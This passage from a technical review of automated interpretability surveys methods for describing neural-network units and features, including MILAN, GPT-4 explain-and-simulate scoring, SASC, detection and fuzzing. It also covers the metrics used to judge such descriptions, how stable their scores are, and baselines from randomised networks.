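Kopf and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures from each description, then measured how often these activated the unit more than ordinary pictures did. Chance would give 50 per cent. MILAN's average ranged from 44 to 65 per cent across six networks, compared with 73 to 96 per cent for a method that chooses among the dataset's labels. MILAN's low scores partly reflect the limits of the image generator, since descriptions such as "similar patterns" or "nothing" are hard even for people to draw. But descriptions that vague also predict little about what activates a unit.

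Each unit in a classifier's final layer stands for a named class, so its correct description is known. Oikarinen and Weng measured how close in meaning the generated descriptions were to the class names. MILAN and Network Dissection scored about the same, with each ahead on one of two measures, and CLIP-Dissect beat both methods. This is a hard test for MILAN, which was trained on units in earlier layers.

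Critics disagree about what is wrong with the wording of MILAN's descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng found them sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, say they are too narrow to capture broad concepts. Both criticisms can be true of different units, and a method that doesn't test its own descriptions can't detect either fault. LINE tests its descriptions by generating pictures of each candidate concept and measuring the unit's response. Later agents that run their own experiments also outperform MILAN.

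### Ablating units by their wording

Hernandez and colleagues argue that such a tool should be judged by whether people can use it, and they tried three uses. In one, they described the units of a ResNet-18 that classifies objects, then ablated units in an order set by the wording of the descriptions. Separate runs began with the units whose descriptions had the most adjectives, nouns, verbs or prepositions. Three more runs ordered the units by the length of their descriptions, their grammatical complexity, and how much their words differed in meaning. They removed 2 per cent of the units at a time, measured the accuracy after each step, and compared the results with five random orders.

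Accuracy fell fastest when Hernandez and colleagues started by removing units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions. Removing units whose descriptions combined very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", lowered accuracy less than removing units at random. They conclude that units for attributes and relations matter more to the network than units that combine unrelated objects.

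The wording of a description therefore carries information about the unit, but perhaps only about which layer it is in. Units described with adjectives are most common in early layers, and units with mixed descriptions are most common in late ones. Damage to an early layer affects every layer after it, so position alone might produce the same pattern. Comparing units within a single layer would test whether the wording carries information beyond position.

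They also tried to exploit a unit whose description mentioned both animals and vehicles. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, the classifier labeled the result "amphibian". They took this to mean that it had confused vehicles with animals. The example is weaker than it looks, because "amphibian" is the class for amphibious vehicles in ImageNet, the classifier's training dataset.

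### Finding face units

Some researchers blur the faces in training pictures to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues next used MILAN in an audit, to check whether networks trained on such pictures still develop units for faces. They took 12 networks trained on a blurred version of ImageNet and their counterparts trained on the ordinary version. They used MILAN to describe a selection of units in each network, then inspected every unit whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". The exemplars for this step came only from unblurred pictures.

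They found 213 face-selective units in the ordinary networks and 142 in the networks trained on images with blurred faces, so blurring reduced the number by only a third. Some of the remaining units seemed to respond most strongly to women's faces or Asian faces, though they also responded to others.

Here MILAN worked as a search tool, and people made the final judgement. They could reject units that MILAN had wrongly flagged, but they never looked at any face unit that MILAN had described as something else, such as "round objects". Both totals are therefore probably too low, and comparing them assumes that MILAN misses about the same share in each group. The counts also show only what the units respond to, not whether the networks use them to classify pictures, because Hernandez and colleagues did not ablate the face units.

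### Deleting text units

The last use did change a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a new ResNet-18 on 1,000 pictures from each of ten object classes. In half of the pictures they printed the correct class name in the top left corner, so the network could learn to read the answer instead of recognising the object. The network got 58.8 per cent of test pictures right when the printed name was random and usually wrong, against 69.9 per cent without the misleading text.

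MILAN's descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers removed each of these units individually and measured how much accuracy fell on validation pictures, which had the same kind of correct labels as the training set. They then deleted the units cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading pictures had risen by 4.9 points to 63.7 per cent, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost because of the text.

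The figure of 13 comes from looking at the misleading test pictures, which someone repairing a real network would not have. Choosing the stopping point from the validation pictures alone gives 8 deletions and a gain of 3.1 points, which is the fairer estimate of what the method can do.

To test how much the descriptions contributed to the gain, Hernandez and colleagues repeated the procedure with all the units, ranking them by measured harm in the same way but ignoring MILAN's descriptions. Accuracy rose by less than 1 point. The ranking alone cannot explain the improvement, so selecting units with the word "text" in their descriptions did identify useful candidates for deletion.

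The descriptions only narrowed 1,024 units to 300, and the researchers then used measurements of the network's behaviour to choose which 13 to delete. Deleting text-labelled units in random order would show how much of the gain comes from the labels alone. The gain also came from deleting all 13 together, so it does not confirm that any particular one of them responds to text, and it provides no evidence about the 287 left in place.

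## Language models that describe units from examples

MILAN learned to describe units from tens of thousands of human descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, needed no such training data. They gave GPT-4 a few passages marked with the activations of a neuron from the much smaller GPT-2 XL and asked it what the neuron responded to.

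### Explain, simulate, score

In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) ran 60,000 random 64-token passages through GPT-2 XL and kept the five on which the neuron being described reached its highest activations. They gave GPT-4 each passage as a list with one token and its activation per line, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron.

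GPT-4 then acted as the simulator. Given only the description and some new text, it predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction was an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the simulator assigned to each. If it assigned 70 per cent to 8 and 30 per cent to 10, the prediction was 8.6.

The score is the correlation between the predictions, s, and the true activations, a, over all the tokens tested:

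r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to them.

The 2023 Alignment Forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied the same procedure to SAE features from a small model, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. GPT-4 described one feature as "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data". One passage that strongly activated the feature contained the 14-token text "for just £5.99 €6.99 $9.99". The table compares the true activations with those a perfectly literal simulator would predict from two descriptions.

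| Token | True activation | Predicted from "dollar sign" | Predicted from "currency symbols" |
|---|---|---|---|
| £ | 5.5 | 0 | 10 |
| € | 3.7 | 0 | 10 |
| $ | 4.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Each of the other 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these 14 tokens, the correlation is 0.55 for "dollar sign" and 0.98 for "currency symbols". The predictions are about twice the true values, but this doesn't affect the correlation, which ignores scale. Over all the test passages, GPT-4's description scored 0.38, and the post suggests that a broader one would have scored higher.

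Most units fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain almost no activity to predict. Researchers therefore often use a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mixture of the unit's strongest passages and random ones. The Alignment Forum post used five of each and found that this score can be misleading. Some directions in its model had high activations throughout any passage full of numbers. With the description "numeric values, sequences, and lists", the simulator scored well by predicting higher activations for those passages than for ordinary text, even though it couldn't predict how the activation varied within a passage.

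### Results on GPT-2 XL

OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The average score was 0.151, and just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had a description that scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in activation on the passages tested. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the descriptions score poorly and that most of the well-described neurons are not very interesting.

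Scores fell in later layers of GPT-2 XL. They also fell steeply as the subject models got larger, possibly because later layers are harder to describe. Scores rose slowly as the models writing the descriptions became stronger. They also rose when the researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's response to them and then revised the description.

A low score may mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad description, that the simulator applied a good one badly, or that the neuron has no short description. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that simulators improved with size but still did worse than people at the same task, so the simulator probably caused some of the low scores.

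### Searching for describable directions

Bills and colleagues also tried changing the unit to suit the description. They started with a random direction in layer 10 and had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations. Then they held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction's weights so that its real activations correlated better with them. The adjusted direction fired on somewhat different text, so they had GPT-4 describe it again and repeated the cycle.

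The directions they found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5 per cent of the scored neurons were below 0.718.

The search shows that a layer whose neurons are hard to describe can contain directions that are easy to describe. It is weaker evidence about how GPT-2 XL works, because the researchers chose the directions to maximise the score. The model might not use a direction that closely matches the phrase "words about cooking". SAEs avoid this particular problem because their training doesn't involve descriptions.

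### The ablation score

Correlation takes no account of whether an error would matter to the model's output. Bills and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, the ablation score. They replace the neuron's activation at every token with the simulator's prediction, let GPT-2 XL finish its computation, and compare its next-token probabilities with the normal ones. For a baseline, they fix the neuron at its average activation instead. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in words is

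ablation score = 1 − (average JSD with simulated activations) / (average JSD with the mean activation)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the altered output with the normal output at each token, and it is zero when the two are identical. In an invented example, fixing the neuron at its mean gives an average divergence of 0.008 and using the simulated values gives 0.002, so the score is 1 − 0.002/0.008 = 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is only as good as the mean scores 0.

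Bills and colleagues ran some experiments with the ablation score but mostly relied on correlation, which they found a reasonable and much cheaper substitute. The ablation score requires a prediction at every token of ordinary text, followed by extra runs of the subject model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) considered replacing a whole layer's activations in the same way. They estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

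The ablation score is only a partial version of the intervention-based tests that Huang and colleagues call for. It gives more weight to errors that change the output, but it still tests a description of the neuron's inputs. The description "fires on full stops" could get a perfect score whether the neuron promotes a capital letter or helps the model count sentences.

### Summarise, then test

In the same month, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) published a different method, SASC (Summarize and Score), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*. SASC does not need a simulator, and it can describe anything that turns text into a number, including the measured response of a small region of a person's brain.

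SASC takes every three-word sequence in a collection of text and records the unit's response to each. It picks 30 at random from the top 50 and asks GPT-3 for five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit the description and ten that do not. SASC then feeds all 20 to the unit and computes

score = (average response to fitting sentences − average response to the others) / σ

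where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's responses to the original text. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 artificial units, each built to measure how close a text was in meaning to a known phrase, such as "related to math". SASC recovered 88 per cent of the phrases, against 75 per cent when they skipped scoring the candidates. With heavy noise added to the units' responses, it recovered 68 per cent with scoring and 46 per cent without, so scoring helped most when the responses were noisy. Atkinson and Feucht point out that the word sequences came from the same datasets that defined the artificial units, which may have made the task too easy. When Singh and colleagues took the sequences from a randomly chosen dataset instead, recovery fell to 67 per cent.

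Three words are often too few to show what a unit responds to. SASC described the unit for "ungrammatical" text as "language", perhaps because short fragments rarely show whether a sentence is grammatical. The score also doesn't detect descriptions that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all sports and the candidate is "tennis", every sentence about tennis will activate the unit, so "tennis" will score as well as "sports".

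### From neurons to SAE features

Bricken and colleagues applied the explain-and-simulate procedure to 4,096 SAE features from a one-layer language model, using Claude 2. Because a unit's strongest responses may not represent the rest, Claude saw 49 examples for each feature:

- ten from the highest range of activation
- two from each of 12 lower ranges
- five chosen at random
- ten that placed the feature's strongest tokens in other contexts, to show whether the word alone was enough

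Claude also saw the next tokens that the feature promoted or suppressed most. Its descriptions predicted activations much better for SAE features than for neurons. However, the median score was even higher for features from an SAE trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of these features fired on one particular token, which made them easy to describe and predict. A high score therefore shows that a unit is simple to describe, which can be true even in a network that has learned nothing.

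EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open-source version of the procedure in July 2024. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run ten million tokens through the model being studied, then show 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The prompt puts double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fired and lists their activations after each passage.

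At this scale, checking descriptions costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features would cost $200. At their prices, simulating each feature on 100 passages with the same model would cost about $36,000. They therefore replaced simulation with simpler tests, such as asking a model which passages fit the description, which cost about a sixth as much.

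In their SAEs, scores were lowest in the first few layers and roughly constant after that, whereas Bills and colleagues found that scores declined in the later layers of GPT-2 XL. That decline may be specific to neurons, or to that model.

### Many drafts per neuron

The largest effort to describe neurons came from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These neurons can take strongly negative values as well as positive ones, so each has two descriptions, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. One neuron, for example, was most positive on mentions of the east and most negative on places in the American Pacific Northwest.

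The main idea was to write many descriptions and keep the best. Choi and colleagues published five drafts for one neuron in the last layer, with their scores:

| Draft | Score |
|---|---|
| "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" | 0.01 |
| "specific delimited terms", particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
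| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

The neuron's exemplars include English, Russian and Italian text that shares little except such fragments. One poor draft seems to describe the brackets that marked active tokens in the prompt. A request for a single description could have returned any of the five.

Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly from a description, because scoring so many drafts with a large prompted simulator would have been too slow. They first trained it on randomly chosen drafts, used it to find the best draft for each of 2,000 other neurons, then trained a second simulator on those best drafts.

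They also fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o mini, on its own best drafts, a form of distillation. It wrote 50 drafts for each of 2,000 neurons, and they trained it to produce the best one directly. With 50 drafts per neuron, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original would have with about 150. For the final database, the fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 drafts of each description, and they used the simulator to pick one.

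The whole project cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. Writing the drafts accounted for three quarters of the cost, and scoring them accounted for the rest.

The trained simulator makes the scores harder to interpret. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 with the trained simulator but 0.38 with an untrained Llama 70B. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn links between wording and activation that no human reader would make, and that descriptions could then score well while becoming less clear to people. Scores from different simulators are therefore not comparable, and the rise from an average of 0.151 in 2023 is by itself little evidence of how much the descriptions improved.

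### What shapes the wording

The same feature can get different descriptions. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows two descriptions of one feature in a Llama model. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "-scale", and o4-mini, using a different prompt, wrote that the feature fires on mentions of "large-scale". Only the first description would lead a reader to expect the feature to fire on "small-scale".

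The description depends heavily on which examples the explainer is shown. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If all the passages shown contain "don't", the explainer has no evidence that the feature also fires after "won't". Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the passages with the strongest activations were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range of activations covered more of the feature's behaviour but sometimes made the description too broad to be useful.

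The choice of text also determines which units have examples. In a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent never fired in their ten-million-token sample. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was only 1 per cent.

The format used to mark activations in the prompt matters more for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues compared the original list of tokens and numbers with simpler layouts, such as ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the simpler layout raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the score rose only from 0.121 to 0.124, well within the margin of error. The simpler layout also used less than half as many tokens, which made it worth adopting even for GPT-4. Choi and colleagues later found that highlighting tokens in running text worked better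 than the list format for GPT-4o mini.

More elaborate prompts have often failed to help. In Choi and colleagues' tests, asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered scores, possibly by making the drafts less varied. One worked example in the prompt also did better than several in those tests. EleutherAI found that step-by-step reasoning led models to dwell on irrelevant details and write vague descriptions, and Paulo and colleagues saw no significant gain from it. All three results come from 2024 models, so they may not hold for newer ones that reason better.

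Stronger models usually write better descriptions, up to a point. Paulo and colleagues found that larger models did better, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than Llama 3.1 70B. They had tuned their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have scored higher with prompts tuned for it.

### Pipelines in 2026

Researchers still use much the same procedure, with newer models and mostly on SAE features. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it the "classical" pipeline: extract features, have a model describe each one from the passages that activate it most strongly, then verify the description. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page still offers OpenAI's 2023 prompt, adapted for newer explainers. By 2026, Neuronpedia users could request new descriptions from Claude 4.5 Haiku. At least one of the older descriptions, by GPT-4o mini, had no score.

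Researchers have not settled on which examples to show the explainer model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) mostly follows Paulo and colleagues, with Gemini 3 Flash as the explainer, but shows it only the passages with the strongest activations. It cuts each passage to 32 tokens around the peak, marks the active span, and gives activations on a scale from 0 to 10. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical pipeline as sampling passages from the whole range of activation, asking for a description of 10 to 20 tokens, and checking it by simulation.

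Some newer systems generate descriptions differently. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains the explainer for the task instead of only prompting it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has a model test its draft description on new inputs and revise it, up to three times by default.

A wrong description can still score well if the explainer and the scorer share a blind spot. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that explainers often contradict each other about the same feature, and that scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same description. They collected descriptions of 16,384 SAE features from three explainers, scored each description in three ways, and treated agreement as a sign of reliability. Because explainers may also agree on the same mistake, they built a tool that directs people to the features most worth checking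 by hand, then uses those people's judgements to classify the rest.

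## Measuring whether a description predicts activation

You can test a description of what makes a unit fire by comparing the inputs that fit the description with the inputs on which the unit fires, but the result depends heavily on how you score the match. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics, most of them already in use, and found that the majority can't reliably tell a correct description from one that is much too broad or narrow.

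### Precision, recall and IoU

Suppose that every input either fits the description or doesn't, and that the unit either fires on it or doesn't. Three ratios compare the two sets:

precision = (inputs that fit and make the unit fire) / (all inputs that fit)

recall = (inputs that fit and make the unit fire) / (all inputs that make the unit fire)

IoU = (inputs that fit and make the unit fire) / (inputs that do either)

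A description that is too broad lowers precision because it covers inputs that don't activate the unit, while one that is too narrow lowers recall because it leaves out inputs that do. Both errors lower intersection over union (IoU), which Network Dissection computed over image regions.

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on pets. In a test set of six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), it fires on the dogs and the cat.

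| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every picture that made the neuron fire shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" each have perfect precision because the neuron fired on both dogs and on the only cat. Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other descriptions. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU, so it also puts "pet" first.

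Much of the published evidence for descriptions measures only recall. In the checks by Zhou and colleagues and by Bau and colleagues, raters judged whether a phrase fitted a unit's exemplars. Raters who saw only the pet neuron's exemplars would say that "animal" fits all of them.

### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which metrics have this kind of blind spot by taking units with a known best description and corrupting the labels that mark which inputs fit it. Their missing-labels test removes about half of those labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. Their extra-labels test marks random other inputs as fitting until the number of labels has about doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score in both tests. They counted a metric as passing if its score fell for more than 90 per cent of units,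 both in real vision and language models and in simulations of units that match a concept perfectly.

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC |
| Miss descriptions that are too broad | recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on a top-and-random sample |
| Miss descriptions that are too narrow | precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
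| Miss both | accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation |
| Inconclusive | the weighted mutual-information score used by CLIP-Dissect, inverse AUPRC |

AUC is the chance that the description ranks a random input on which the unit fires above a random input on which it doesn't. AUPRC summarises precision at every level of recall. The inverse versions swap the roles of the description and the activation.

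Most of the failures happen because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 100,000 inputs, and a description fits those 10 plus 10 others. The description's IoU is only 0.5, but its accuracy, the share of all inputs it predicts correctly, is 0.9999 because it is right about nearly all of the inputs on which the unit doesn't fire. Even balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on inputs where the unit fires with the accuracy on the rest, is 0.99995. This situation is normal for SAE features because SAE training pushes them to fire rarely.

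The results also explain why SASC accepts descriptions that are too narrow, such as "tennis" for a unit that responds to all sports. Its score is a form of mean activation difference, comparing the unit's average response to sentences that fit the description with its average response to those that don't. Oikarinen and colleagues find the same problem in any metric that relies on generated inputs, because generating pictures of tennis doesn't show which of the other test pictures also contain it.

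Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample of inputs, but not on the top-and-random samples that researchers often use for simulation scores. Half of such a sample consists of the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, which makes the correlation behave more like recall. On real units, doubling the labels lowered the correlation in 99.9 per cent of cases with uniform samples, but in only 60 per cent with top-and-random samples.

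Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the metrics on units with known functions, such as the final-layer neurons of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC at 0.84. F1 and IoU scored 0.81, perhaps because they reduce each activation to "fires" or "doesn't fire". Recall scored 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test, so a metric that misses one kind of error can still be useful when the candidate descriptions don't contain that error.

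### An audit of the best GPT-4 descriptions

Huang and colleagues had already found that bad descriptions could get good top-and-random scores. They randomly sampled 300 OpenAI descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with scores of at least 0.8. According to OpenAI, a description with that score explains most of what strongly activates the neuron.

For each description, the researchers built two sets of sentences. For the first, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, to test whether the neuron fired on them. For the second, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those words fitted the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid and discarded the rest. For descriptions about spelling they used a program instead, because GPT-3.5 doesn't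 receive text as individual letters.

GPT-4's descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. On average, the neurons did not activate on about a third of the words their descriptions covered, and the descriptions missed half of the words that did activate them. Randomly matched descriptions had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain information about the neurons.

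Some errors are hard to guess from the descriptions. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in one of the test sentences. One labelled "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". One for four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and fired somewhere in a sentence about revamping a website.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, however weak. GPT-4 had seen only the passages with the strongest activations, so this low threshold may partly explain the low recall. It can't explain the low precision, because a low threshold makes it easier for a neuron to count as firing.

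The correlation between F1 and the original GPT-4 score was −0.1. All 300 descriptions had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker when one variable barely varies. The original score may therefore still separate good descriptions from terrible ones, but within this range, a higher score is no reason to trust one description over another.

They also show how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and that GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000 and 2001". If a test contains the two years equally often, the description's precision is 0.5. OpenAI's score used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The strongest passages all contain "2000", so the description handles them correctly. Only a random passage that contains "2001" is likely to expose the error. If a fraction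 p of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

for small p. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test will miss the error about 99.5 per cent of the time. Drawing more random passages helps only slowly. Huang and colleagues instead deliberately look for sentences that fit the description, which is how they found so many cases where the neuron didn't fire.

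### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues proposed detection and fuzzing, two alternatives to simulation that need less compute. Both use the description as a yes-or-no classifier. The researchers reason that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting whether it fires captures most of what a simulator would have to predict.

In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages on which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of activation, and 100 on which it doesn't. Many descriptions fail on weaker activations, and scoring only the passages with the strongest activations would have hidden this.

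Detection and fuzzing save even more money over simulation when the scoring model is commercial. The efficient form of simulation requires the probabilities that the scoring model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not reveal. Simulation can instead predict one token at a time, but this costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

Each test partly covers a gap in the other. Detection doesn't require the description to identify the right token. If a feature fires on full stops in legal documents, the description "legal text" could score well on detection but would score badly on fuzzing. Fuzzing can give a high score to a description that names the right token but omits the context. For example, the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" could be described simply as "the word 'stop'". That description would get a perfect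 fuzzing score, because the mark is on "stop" in the correctly marked passages and on unrelated words in the others.

Detection should catch that mistake, but only if some of the silent passages contain "stop" in another context, and few random passages will. The same problem arose with "2000" and "2001". EleutherAI, which developed both tests, acknowledged in its first account of them that they favour recall and that random passages are weak evidence of precision. To address this, it tried drawing the silent examples from passages that activate a similar feature. It also tried having a model write ten passages that fit the description, then checking whether the feature fires on them. Many descriptions failed this second check, either because they left out necessary context or because the model wrote poor passages.

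In that first account, fuzzing also failed badly on wrongly marked passages, which the scoring model seemed unable to recognise. Fuzzing did better in a later comparison of test scores with human ratings. Judges rated how well 81 descriptions matched about 700 passages, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the activation. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. They recommend using more than one test.

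### How stable the scores are

A useful score should stay roughly the same when you repeat the test with different examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this for about 250 SAE features in each of two language models. The study varied the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of each description, one at a time. It then calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 means each feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table gives the results for the larger model, Apertus-8B.

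| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Detection scores were the most stable overall. Fuzzing scores changed even when the description was only paraphrased, which is hard to reconcile with fuzzing's good agreement with people in the earlier comparison. The two studies used different models and different versions of the test, which may explain the disagreement.

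The low figures for the random draw are the most troubling, because the chance selection of passages shouldn't affect which features are easy to describe. The average over many features barely changed. In the smaller model, for example, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw were no more likely than chance to be in the top ten on another. Average scores may therefore be repeatable even when the scores of individual features aren't, which is a problem for anyone who uses scores to pick features for steering or close study.

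van der Ben and colleagues drew their passages from only 10,000 short sequences per source, or 320,000 tokens, whereas Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens. A larger sample might give steadier results. Changes between sources can also be real, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, where this explanation doesn't work.

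They also compared three SAE designs. The design accounted for at most 11 per cent of the variation in scores, less than the testing choices combined. A small difference between two SAEs' published scores may come entirely from differences in how their developers tested them.

### Features of untrained networks

A description can also score highly when there is little for it to reveal. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

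They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three kinds of randomised copy. The first was the model before any training. In the second, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of the original weights. The third was the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the model's input and output. As a control, they also ran the trained model with new random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

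Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

Random weights scramble a word's representation in the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a feature that fires on one particular word. In the untrained copy of the largest model, one feature fires on "trainers", both in a passage about tennis coaches and in one about Asics running shoes. The description "the word 'trainers'" would predict well when this feature fires, but Llama's description began with "nouns denoting people who train others", which doesn't cover the shoes.

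Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as you would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. Features of the randomised models mostly activated on one or a few tokens at every depth. Only the trained models had features that activated on many different tokens and whose descriptions still predicted their activation well.

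A description such as "the word 'small'" may be entirely accurate for a feature of a random network, so a high average score is not evidence that the SAE has found concepts the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the network as a baseline, and measuring how abstract the features are. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

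A low score can mean that the description is poor or that the feature is hard to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that description-based scores mix up the two, and propose measuring interpretability without any description.

### Scores without reading the description

A scorer could also get good results from clues in the test itself. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in published test data using simple rules that ignore both the description and the text.

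The clearest case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia. To make a wrongly marked passage, the software marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many are active in the real examples. But in the real examples, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the passage's highest. The wrong passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. In one test of a GPT-2 feature, every wrong passage had two marks and every right one had one, so counting marks gave the correct answer all 25 times.

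Chen applied the counting rule to 1,001 stored tests covering 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. The rule requires the number of marks in the wrong passages as an input. A version that infers this number from the marks alone scored 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but results on a small set of Gemma features were unclear.

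Position can also reveal the answer. Neuronpedia's stored passages for these features are 17 tokens long and usually centred on the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91 per cent of them. A "simulator" that always predicts high activation on the ninth token and none elsewhere has an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the same position in the wrong ones, so a rule that checks for that position has a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

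To test whether language models use these clues, Chen gave the wrong passages the same pattern of marks as the right ones. The counting rule's score fell to chance, but the score of the Llama model that had judged many of the original tests hardly changed, which suggests that the model had not relied on the marks. Another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a correctly marked passage when the centre token was unmarked. It may have relied on position, or such passages may be harder to judge.

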